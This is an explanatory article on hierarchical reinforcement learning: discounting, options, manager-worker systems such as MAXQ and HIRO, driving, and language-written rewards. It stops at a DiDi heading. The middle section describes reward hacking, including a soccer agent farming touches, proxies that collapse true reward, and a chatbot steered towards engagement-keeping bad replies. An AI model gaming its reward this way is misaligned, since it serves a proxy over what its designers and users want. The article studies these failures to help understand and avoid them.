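# How slow value estimators steer fast policies in hierarchical reinforcement learning

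## Two layers, two time scales: the background

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program makes decisions on more than one time scale. In the common two-layer arrangement, a fast layer chooses each action (a motor command, a word, the next video in a feed) from the current input, with little or no look-ahead. A slow layer acts less often or looks further ahead. It estimates long-run reward and uses the estimate to direct the fast layer, choose among its proposals, or stop it. Researchers worked out the basic forms in the 1990s. Engineers have since used this structure, strictly or loosely, in simulated and physical robots, ride-hailing dispatch, recommender systems, chatbots and agents built on large language models.

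A hierarchical system can behave badly even when its fast layer nearly always produces sensible actions, because the slow layer's value estimate may measure the wrong thing or measure the right thing inaccurately. How badly the system behaves depends on how far into the future the estimate extends and how strongly it influences the fast layer. Each of these ideas has an exact definition in reinforcement learning, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out many of their consequences.

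### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints, and takes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a number, the reward. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions; today it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

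G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. Murphy also describes a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 just past the bottom end. If γ is 0, only the cell next to the exit has any value, because rewards beyond the next step do not count. If γ is 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer down to up, since it can eventually reach the reward either way and delay does not reduce the reward's value. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is best.

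The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. A value estimator, or critic, is a learned function that approximates V or Q.

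Such an estimator can learn before a task ends, because the return from the current state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. After each step, the estimator can shift its earlier prediction towards the reward received plus γ times its prediction for the new state. This is efficient, but the training targets then consist partly of the estimator's own predictions, so an error about a late state spreads back to the earlier states that lead there.

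### How far ahead a layer reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Researchers use this sum as a rule of thumb for the number of future steps that matter, called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds. The weights shrink gradually and don't drop to zero at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. Murphy also interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step.

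If a slow layer decides once every 10 fast steps and applies the same γ = 0.99 once per decision, its effective horizon is 100 decisions. That is about 1,000 fast steps, ten times the horizon of a fast layer with the same discount factor. The reward 500 fast steps away, nearly worthless to the fast layer, is only 50 decisions away for the slow layer and keeps about 60% of its value.

Hierarchical methods commonly discount once per decision at each level. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues let the slow layer of their simulated robots decide every 10 steps. They train its value estimate to match the undiscounted sum of the rewards over those steps plus γ times the estimated value of the state that follows. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) describes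 this form of discounting as the usual assumption, with each level having its own time index.

For the slow layer, the same arithmetic makes the problem shorter, since 1,000 fast steps become 100 decisions. However, *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that a planner that groups many detailed states into a few large regions can use a shorter horizon only if the fast behaviours stay inside each region for a long time. If even one behaviour can leave a region in one step, the coarse problem needs the same discount factor as the detailed one, so its horizon is no shorter.

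A hierarchy's success does not always come from learning over longer time scales. Nachum and colleagues varied the length of the slow layer's training steps separately from how long its decisions lasted during data collection. Training over more than one step at a time helped, but lengthening the steps further showed no clear benefit. They concluded that most of the benefit on their tasks came from exploration. An agent that commits to a target for several steps explores more widely, so it finds rewards that it would miss if it only varied its actions randomly at each step.

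### Options

The first classic form of hierarchy is the option, which comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. The slow layer picks an option, the option's policy picks the individual actions until the option terminates, and then the slow layer picks again.

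Since options last different lengths of time, the ordinary one-step value equation no longer fits. Its replacement is the value equation of a semi-Markov decision process, which is a decision problem whose actions take varying amounts of time. If option o starts in state s, lasts k steps and ends in state s′, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹·rₖ + γᵏ·V(s′) ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring, including the duration k. An option earns its discounted rewards along the way, plus γᵏ times the value of the place where it ends.

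The factor γᵏ discounts the value of the state where an option ends according to the number of steps k the option takes. Suppose one option takes 5 steps and ends in a state worth 10, another takes 50 steps and ends in a state worth 15, and neither earns any reward on the way. At γ = 0.99, the short option is worth 9.5 and the long one 9.1, so the slow layer should take the short one. If γ is instead applied only once per decision, the values become 9.9 and 14.9, and the long option is clearly better. The choice of convention can therefore change which option the slow layer takes when durations vary, but it affects only the length of the slow layer's horizon when every decision lasts the same number of steps. Under the γᵏ convention, options reduce the number of decisions within the horizon but don't extend it in fast steps.

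Options can make planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues built a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. Their planner improved its value estimates in repeated sweeps over the grid. Accurate values spread from the goal by only one cell per sweep when the planner used single moves, but when it used the doorway options and the goal was a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps.

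They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The doorway options alone could no longer solve the task because each of them stops at a doorway, so they had to give the planner single moves again as well as the options. Planning only with options speeds up the search by ruling out some behaviours, but it sometimes rules out the best one. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from learning the motor control afresh, but it fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

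### Managers and workers

In the second classic form, the slow layer can set tasks for the layer below instead of choosing from a menu. Dayan and Hinton modelled this form on a feudal estate in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. Managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for their own subordinates, and only the lowest level acts on the world. When there are two levels, researchers now call them the manager and the worker. The manager sets subgoals, which are targets that the worker should reach within a limited number of steps.

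The system rests on a principle that Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding. A worker receives reward for reaching the subgoal its manager sets, even if the overall task fails, and receives nothing if it misses the subgoal but completes the task by luck. Only the top level receives the reward for the overall task. A companion principle, information hiding, limits each level's information to the detail it needs for its own choices, so a manager does not need to track every step its workers take.

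The researchers tested the feudal scheme on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, repeatedly divided into quarters. Each intermediate manager could order a move north, south, east or west at its own scale, or a search within the current region. The feudal learner was slower than an ordinary one at first because it wasted many moves on orders it could not yet carry out. Later it learned much faster, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the size of the difference is less informative than its direction.

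Reward hiding is a sensible way to train because a worker can learn to move around well long before the manager has learned where to send it. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) keeps this principle in its system HIRO, whose worker earns reward only for approaching the manager's target. But the worker's reward then doesn't reflect mistakes in the manager's orders, and a more capable worker carries out mistaken orders more reliably.

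Fast policies in an options system can instead train directly on the reward from the environment, as they did in the system that Nachum, Tang and colleagues tested. Murphy points out that a hierarchy of options can in principle match the best possible flat policy, whereas a feudal one may fall short because each level optimises its own local goal. Some skills, such as driving in a circle, also have no goal state to aim for.

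### Ways to steer a fast layer

A slow layer can act on a fast one in five main ways, one of which is setting subgoals. It can also set weights or parameters inside the fast layer's decision rule, such as how heavily a feed's ranking formula weights likes relative to watch time. A third way is to select among the fast layer's candidate outputs. In the simplest version, best-of-N selection, the fast layer produces N candidates and the system uses the one with the highest value estimate.

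The slow layer can also switch, ending a running behaviour early, or veto, blocking an action before it takes effect. In a switching rule for options, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing afresh at every step, and interrupts the option if choosing afresh is worth more. Sutton and colleagues, who give this rule, prove that it never makes the policy worse if the values are correct. The proof doesn't cover incorrect values, with which the agent can cut short a good behaviour for a bad one.

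Finally, the slow layer can supply the training signal. The fast layer takes an action, the value estimator assigns it an advantage, and training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Removing the slow layer undoes the effects of selecting, switching and vetoing, which leave the fast layer unchanged, but training changes the fast layer itself, so the estimator's influence, including its errors, remains after the estimator is removed.

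How hard the slow layer pushes matters as much as the route. A common formula for a soft push takes the fast layer's original probabilities π₀ and reweights them by the value estimate:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(Q(a)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The parameter β controls how strongly the value estimate steers the fast layer. A large β leaves the fast layer almost unchanged, while with a β near zero the value estimate determines the decision. Among all policies, the one given by the formula maximises expected value minus β times a standard measure of the distance from π₀.

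A chatbot's fast policy might give a good reply with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, while a faulty value estimator scores the good reply 1 and the bad reply 3. Each reply's weight is its probability multiplied by e^(score/β). At β = 1, the good reply gets weight 0.9·e¹ ≈ 2.45 and the bad one 0.1·e³ ≈ 2.01, so the bad reply's share rises from 10% to about 45%. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9·e² ≈ 6.65 and 0.1·e⁶ ≈ 40.3, and the bad reply's share is about 86%.

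| β | Share of the bad reply |
|---|---|
| No reweighting | 10% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% |

The fast layer and the size of the error are the same in all these rows. Only the gap between the two scores affects the result, so scores of 101 and 103 would do the same damage as 1 and 3. The fast layer's existing probabilities offer some protection because the estimate has to overcome odds of nine to one, but it does so once β falls below about 0.9. If the fast layer gives a reply zero probability, that probability stays at zero however highly the estimator scores the reply.

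Best-of-N selection behaves similarly, with N in the role of β. With the same faulty scores, a bad reply is selected whenever the candidates include one, which happens 34% of the time with 4 candidates and 81% with 16. Adding candidates would improve the result if the scores were right.

### Wrong rewards and wrong estimates

One source of scores like 1 and 3 might be the reward. Designers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they train on a proxy reward instead. A proxy is misspecified if it ranks some behaviour differently from how the designers would. Murphy mentions a soccer-playing agent that earns a little extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Such an agent is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that undermines, or fails to serve, what the designers want.

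Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

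The proxy and true rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are truly worth twice as much. A proxy that ignores small differences in value can also be either unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (truly worth 3).

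Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same score. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in which returns rise. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, because such small changes are still possible among them.

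Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This applies to a slow layer that can only choose among a few fixed behaviours, although the proxy its designers wrote may not be an unhackable one. A proxy counts as hackable if some change of policy within the set would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, even if training never finds that change. The evidence on whether training does find such changes is mixed. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In the pattern they describe, the true reward first rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing, so early success is weak evidence that a proxy is sound.

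The other source of bad scores is the value estimator, which may predict the reward wrongly even when the reward is exactly what the designers want. It may have been trained on too few examples of the situation at hand, or on its own earlier errors. Choosing the action with the highest score adds another bias. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others. The winning action is then the one with the most favourable error, so the chance that its score is too high is more than 99.9%.

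Hierarchies have an additional problem, as Murphy explains, because the worker keeps learning while the manager does. The same subgoal therefore produces different behaviour as training continues. The manager's old experience reflects how the worker used to behave, so value estimates built on it can be wrong even though every record was accurate at the time.

In the chatbot example, a wrong reward and a wrong estimate produce the same scores and the same 86% of bad replies. If the reward counts minutes of conversation and the bad reply really does keep people talking, the estimate of 3 is correct and the fault is in the reward. If the reward measures whether the reply helped and the estimator has overrated a rare kind of reply, the fault is in the estimate. Running the system for a while exposes a wrong estimate, because the bad replies earn less reward than predicted, and more data will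 correct the scores. It doesn't expose a wrong reward, because people keep talking for as long as predicted. Detecting that fault requires a measurement from outside the reward, such as asking users later whether they were glad of the conversation. Better estimation makes a wrong reward more dangerous, because the system gets better at pursuing it.

The discount factor belongs on the reward side of this distinction because, as Murphy notes, the designer chooses it, just like the reward function. An estimator that is perfectly accurate about the next 10 steps can still rank two actions wrongly for someone who cares about the next 1,000. Extending the horizon fixes this, but it also makes available strategies that take many steps to increase a misspecified reward. For this reason, the training method MONA keeps the agent's own optimisation short-sighted.

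### What counts as hierarchical reinforcement learning

Klissarov and colleagues describe hierarchical reinforcement learning as splitting a policy into a library of sub-policies, each of which governs behaviour over a stretch of time, and a mechanism that determines how to invoke them. A slow estimate placed over a fast policy does not always make a hierarchy in this sense. The library can be a single worker that accepts any target as input, since each target produces a different behaviour.

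Companion chatbots that pick the highest-scoring of several replies do not meet this definition, because they have one fast policy and a filter. Video and audio feeds that use long-run predictions to adjust a ranking rule do not meet it either. MONA is a way of training an agent rather than a hierarchy. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, looks more like a manager with a worker, because its planner passes intended moves to a dialogue model. The resemblance is mainly structural, since the dialogue model learned to write by imitating human players and not from reward for carrying out the plan.

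Dispatch at the ride-hailing company DiDi is a borderline case. Trips vary in duration, so the equation for options suits them well, but the value estimate is used to match drivers to passengers, not to select sub-policies from a library. A physical robot would qualify if its value estimate chose whole skills, such as picking up a cup, but not if it chose corrections to single movements. Among language-model agents, a planner that hands over entire subtasks fits the definition, while a critic that only scores each turn shares just the slow-over-fast structure. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits because it uses a trained orchestrator, a language model that splits a task and assigns the parts to other model instances, called subagents.

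The clearest example is the simulated robot with a manager and a worker. The manager sets a new target every few steps, and the worker pursues it until the next one arrives. They learn from different rewards.

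## Manager and worker agents in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can record every subgoal and reward and restart the task thousands of times. In small mazes, they can also work out the best possible behaviour and compare it with what the agent learned. They can therefore tell whether a failure came from the manager or the worker. In the earliest system described here, a programmer wrote each subtask by hand. Later systems learned their own subgoals, and in a method from 2026, a language model writes a separate reward for each level.

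### The value of a subtask

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) introduced MAXQ, a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy and a value estimate for each one. In the paper's example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid must fetch a passenger from one marked square and deliver them to another. The reward is -1 for each action and 20 for a delivery. The top-level task, Root, calls a subtask Get and then a subtask Put. Both call Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given square.

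MAXQ writes the value of calling a child task a during subtask i as the sum of two terms:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent can expect while the child runs. The completion function C(i, s, a) is the reward it can expect from then until subtask i ends.

Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from the passenger. The move north earns −1 and completes Navigate, so the completion term for Navigate is 0. The pick-up then completes Get and earns −1, so the completion term for Get is −1. The remaining seven moves and the put-down earn −8, and the delivery earns 20, so the completion term for Root is 12. The value of the starting state is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

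Splitting up the value by subtask saves memory only if subtasks can leave out parts of the state. Dietterich counts 14,000 stored numbers for the taxi task if every subtask uses the full state, compared with 3,000 for an ordinary flat learner. But Get does not depend on the passenger's destination, and Navigate does not depend on whether anyone is in the taxi, so each can be stored without that information.

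### Pseudo-rewards and the two-room maze

The reward for a delivery arrives only after the Get subtask has ended, so Get needs its own measure of success. In MAXQ, the programmer specifies when each subtask ends and assigns a pseudo-reward to each state in which it can end. Dietterich set the pseudo-reward to 0 for the intended endings and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, for all others. The subtask's policy then maximises the real reward plus the pseudo-reward.

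Reasonable pseudo-rewards can produce a poor result, as Dietterich shows with a maze of two rooms. A robot starts in the left room and must reach a goal in the right room, and each move gives a reward of -1. Two doors connect the rooms. The subtask Exit ends at either door with a pseudo-reward of 0, so its best policy is to take the nearer door. But the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. A robot that is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one therefore takes the lower door and reaches the goal in eight moves, although the upper route takes six.

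Each part of this policy is optimal for its own reward. Exit leaves the left room as quickly as possible, and the second subtask takes the shortest path from the door to the goal. Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is not hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy could have produced a better policy that always uses the upper door.

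If the programmer sets the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one, Exit takes the right door from every square. However, those numbers are the values of the two doors under the best overall policy, which the agent was supposed to find. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed starting from guessed values, solving the whole hierarchy, correcting the guesses and repeating. They proved that this procedure reaches the best policy the hierarchy allows, but it isn't always faster than learning without a hierarchy.

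A badly defined subtask can also stop the robot from ever finishing. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the second subtask as a success if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most squares in that room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks out, Exit sends it back in, and this repeats forever. Counting only the goal as success prevents this loop. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make.

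MAXQ does protect the parent task from one effect of a bad pseudo-reward. If a subtask's value included pseudo-rewards, the parent would plan using rewards that the real task never gives. MAXQ therefore learns two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and determines the subtask's own actions, and the parent uses the other, which excludes it. In the maze, the parent's estimate for the robot near the lower door is −8, which is correct. But the parent cannot change which door Exit takes, and can only call a different subtask if the programmer has provided one.

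### HIRO: subgoals that the manager learns

In HIRO, the 2018 system by Nachum and colleagues, no programmer writes the subtasks. Every c steps the manager issues a goal g, which is a desired change in the position of the robot's body and joints. The worker then chooses each movement. For a movement that takes the robot from state s to state s′, it earns

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

which is minus the distance that still separates the robot from its target. If the robot is at 0 and the goal is +5, moving to 2 earns −3 and standing still earns −5. After a move to 2, HIRO rewrites the goal as +3, so that the target stays in the same place. At the end of the c steps, the manager receives the sum of the task rewards from that period and issues a new goal.

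HIRO measures this distance in the robot's positions, so the worker can learn from it immediately. FeUdal Networks, an earlier manager-and-worker system, expressed goals in a representation that the network had to learn first. When Nachum and colleagues used such a representation in HIRO, the robot failed on all three of their navigation tasks.

The manager learns from stored records of earlier decisions because reusing them takes far fewer trials than collecting new experience for every update. But the records go out of date as the worker changes. For example, a record from early in training might show that the manager set a goal five metres east and the worker moved one metre north.

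HIRO corrects the record by replacing the old goal with one that fits the recorded movements, a step called relabelling. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the displacement that occurred, and eight random variations on that displacement. For each candidate, it computes the movements the current worker would make, and it keeps the candidate whose movements come closest to those in the record. In this example, that would be roughly "one metre north". The task reward and the final state in the record stay the same.

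Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In Ant Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Maze, it walks round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, if the ant heads straight for the target, it pushes a movable block into its path, so it must first walk round the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the ant must push a block into a chasm and use it as a bridge.

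In 2018, HIRO's best policies succeeded in an average of 99% of attempts in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall, across ten training runs of ten million steps each. The best rival results were 16%, 56% and 7%, all from variants of FeUdal Networks that HIRO's researchers had rebuilt themselves. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks, and relabelling clearly helped only in Ant Push and Ant Fall. The researchers also tried training the worker on random goals for two million steps and then freezing it, which makes relabelling unnecessary. This beat HIRO in Ant Gather but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needs different movements at different stages. They concluded that relabelling was still an imperfect correction.

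### What later systems changed

After HIRO replaces a goal in a record, training updates the value of the replacement and gives no direct evidence about the goal the manager originally chose. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, instead estimate the value of a chosen goal at every step, accounting for how many steps remain before the manager's next decision. In Ant Fall, their agents succeeded in 32.8% of attempts, compared with 9.6% for their own run of HIRO. In Ant Push, the figures were 14% and 0%, but with only five training runs, the uncertainty range included zero difference. The success rates from 2018 are higher, but they describe the best policy found during training and come from a different implementation, so the informative comparison is within each study.

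Other researchers have changed which goals the manager proposes. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals*, argue that relabelling does not make the manager adapt promptly to a changed worker. Their manager generates subgoals with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a proposal step by step. A second statistical model steers the proposals towards subgoals that past experience supports. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) adds a graph of the environment to HIRO and to a successor that favours easily reachable subgoals, and reports higher success for both.

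*S3* (2026) gives the manager an extra reward for subgoals that the current worker can carry out reliably. This makes plans more achievable, but if the extra reward is too large, the manager can get more reward from easy subgoals than from useful ones.

The worker's skill also limits how much better subgoals help. In *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more expressive hierarchical policy brought large gains when the agent was a point moving through a maze, but no consistent gains when it was an ant or a humanoid, for which walking itself is difficult.

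### Separate time scales for driving

*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-layer design to simulated motorway driving. The manager chooses a lane and a target point in it once a second, and the system computes a smooth path from these choices. The worker sets the steering angle and acceleration ten times a second.

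This worker receives the task reward directly, unlike HIRO's worker. The reward covers safety, speed and smooth control. The manager's reward is the average of the worker's rewards over the period. After a crash, a fixed penalty replaces the average, because averaging would shrink a penalty of 10 in one of ten steps to 1, and the manager would learn too little from collisions.

Both layers also have a safety check. If the manager's planned path is too risky, the system picks the highest-valued alternative below a risk threshold, or the least risky one if none is below it. If danger arises between the manager's decisions, the system can move the worker's action towards what a cautious conventional controller would do, or end the period early so the manager decides again.

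In tests, the system earned an average total reward of 85.0 without the safety checks and 89.1 with them. A flat policy that controlled the car directly earned 68.2. The checks reduced the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.03% with almost no loss of speed. The flat policy had a lower collision rate, 0.01%, but it drove at 8.9 metres per second, compared with the system's 12.6, and rarely changed lanes.

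These results do not show that separate time scales are enough. Two earlier systems with the same one-second and tenth-of-a-second split earned 78.9 and 79.3, while a system whose layers shared one time scale earned 81.4. The form of the manager's guidance probably also mattered, since the new system combines a choice of lane with an exact target point. On recorded motorway traffic, its lead over the best earlier system shrank to about one point, well within the variation between episodes.

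### Two rewards from one instruction

In all these systems, the rewards mainly describe getting the task done. People often also care about the order of the steps and the way a robot carries them out. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, let a designer state such wishes in plain language and turn them into two reward functions:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) is for the manager. It scores the choice of subtask o in state s after the previous subtask o⁻.
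- r_L(s, o, a) is for the worker. It scores action a in state s during subtask o.

The system adds the first to the task reward and the second to the worker's pseudo-reward for completing subtasks.

A flat reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot should fetch more food after delivering food, and more medicine after delivering medicine. If the state after both deliveries is the same, a flat reward gives the next move the same score in both cases. The manager's reward can differ between the two cases because it also depends on the previous subtask. Similarly, the worker's reward can require caution during one subtask and not during another. The proof assumes that the state doesn't already include the previous and current subtasks. A designer could add them, and a flat reward could then express the same preferences, but that amounts to building the hierarchy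 into the state.

The language model GPT-4o writes the rewards as short programs. Its prompt contains a description of the task, parts of the simulator's code, the lists of subtasks and actions, and the designer's wishes. GPT-4o first writes eight candidate rewards for the worker. The system discards programs that contain errors or refer to unavailable variables, trains a worker on each of the rest, and keeps the workers that complete their subtasks often enough. It then repeats these steps for the manager, keeping the policies that complete the whole task. The system doesn't check whether the robot follows the designer's wishes when it selects workers or managers.

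Qian and colleagues tested three simulated domains. In Rescue World, a robot should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the other, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a household simulator, it should alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. In Kitchen, it should chop salad ingredients in a given order. The workers in Kitchen were fixed, so only the manager's reward varied. The table gives the average total reward and, in brackets, the share of policies that followed the wishes perfectly.

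| Domain | Task reward only | With flat reward | With hierarchical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 73.8 (0%) | 85.1 (12.5%) | 94.0 (69.2%) |
| iTHOR | 12.3 (0%) | 3.3 (0%) | 37.7 (62.5%) |
| Kitchen | 0.75 (0%) | 0.80 (10%) | 1.08 (92.9%) |

The flat and hierarchical figures cover only the policies that completed the task, out of 24 candidates per entry. Ratings from thirty human raters, who did not know which method produced which video, mostly agreed with these figures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters gave the hierarchical agents 4.47 for the chopping order and the flat ones 1.70. The two received similar ratings for safety in Rescue World, which a flat reward can express because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something.

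In iTHOR, the flat reward was worse than no extra reward. GPT-4o could not determine from the state whether the robot was on its way to an egg, so its programs penalised closeness to the stool only when the robot picked up or put down an object, which gave the robot no incentive to avoid the stool on the way.

Expert-written rewards show how much of the gap comes from the language model. In Kitchen, the experts' flat reward worked perfectly, so a flat reward could express the desired behavior, but GPT-4o had mostly failed to write one. In iTHOR, the experts' flat reward kept the robot away from the stool during every subtask, even those that didn't involve an egg, and none of the resulting policies followed the alternation rule perfectly.

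### Errors at the top and at the bottom

The effect of a wrong reward depends on which layer receives it. The two gridworlds below illustrate this, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

#### Illustration: a wrong reward for the manager

A robot must carry a parcel across an empty grid of 5 by 5 squares, from the bottom left corner to a customer in the top right corner, eight moves away. The manager sets a target every four steps, and the worker always reaches it. The manager receives a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel, which ends the task. To encourage progress, the designers also give the manager a reward of 3 whenever a four-step period ends with the robot at a halfway checkpoint in the bottom right corner.

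If the discount factor γ applies once per decision, going to the checkpoint and then to the customer is worth 3 + 10γ. Going to the checkpoint and staying there is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, delivering is worth 8 and staying is worth 6, so the robot delivers the parcel. At γ = 0.9, delivering is worth 12 and staying is worth 30, so the robot stays at the checkpoint and never delivers it. The two plans are worth the same at γ = 0.7. A longer horizon makes this manager worse for the customer, and improving the worker doesn't help, because the worker already reaches every target.

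The designers can repair the checkpoint reward by giving it the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is any score for states. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, a result cited in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), which studies a gridworld with a deliberate gap between proxy and true reward. If φ is 3 at the checkpoint and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 3γ on arrival, loses 3 on departure, and loses 3 − 3γ for each period it waits. Staying forever is then worth 0 and delivering is worth 10γ, as they would be without a checkpoint reward.

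Trained agents can also score well without pursuing the aim of a game. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, the player should climb to a young kangaroo at the top but can also score by punching enemies. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, trained a standard flat learner called C51, which averaged 13,854 points and never reached the second floor. They then wrote a manager as a set of logical rules that chose among fixed workers for subtasks such as climbing. A new C51 agent learned from recordings of this hierarchy playing the game. It averaged only 8,193 points but reached the fourth floor in every test run, so the agent with the lower score came closer to the aim of the game. The manager's rules contained that aim directly and did not depend on the misleading score. In another game, *Seaquest*, the same method gave no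 clear gain, which the researchers suggest may be due to poor rules or poorly defined subtasks.

#### Illustration: a wrong reward for the worker

Now the manager has the correct reward, which is 10 for a delivery and nothing else. In the bottom row, the robot is in the second column and the customer is in the fourth. A wall fills the three lowest squares of the column between them. The way round takes eight moves: three up, two right and three down. The manager sets a target every eight steps and chooses the customer's square, which the robot can just reach in time. As in HIRO, the worker's reward after each step is the negative of the straight-line distance from the robot to the target, which ignores the wall.

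If the worker takes the detour, the distances after each move are about 2.2, 2.8, 3.6, 3.2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so its total is about −17.8. If it stays where it is, the distance is 2 after each of the eight steps, and the total is −16. The worker therefore stays, and the manager's plan fails even though it is sound. With nine steps per order, staying would total −18 and the worker would take the detour. A longer horizon helps this worker, although it harmed the manager at the checkpoint.

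The manager can also work around the fault. Its value estimate for the direct order falls because that order earns nothing. If the manager instead tries the square just above the wall as a first target, the worker gets there in four moves and can reach the customer in four more on the next order. A worker cannot correct a faulty manager this way, because under reward hiding its own reward contains no information about the parcel.

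The manager can correct the worker's fault only if the fault reduces the task reward. If the worker reaches every target on time but passes too close to the stool in iTHOR, and the task reward does not penalize this, the manager records only successes. A separate reward for how the worker moves, like the one Qian and colleagues use, then addresses the fault more directly.

Another approach makes the lower level's reward depend on the overall task. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in a three-level system, where each sub-manager's reward is the top manager's advantage for the goal it received. The sub-manager gets a higher reward when pursuing that goal serves the overall task better than the manager's average choice would. But because this reward comes from the manager's value estimate, errors in that estimate also affect the sub-manager's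 training.

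## Ride-hailing dispatch at DiDi

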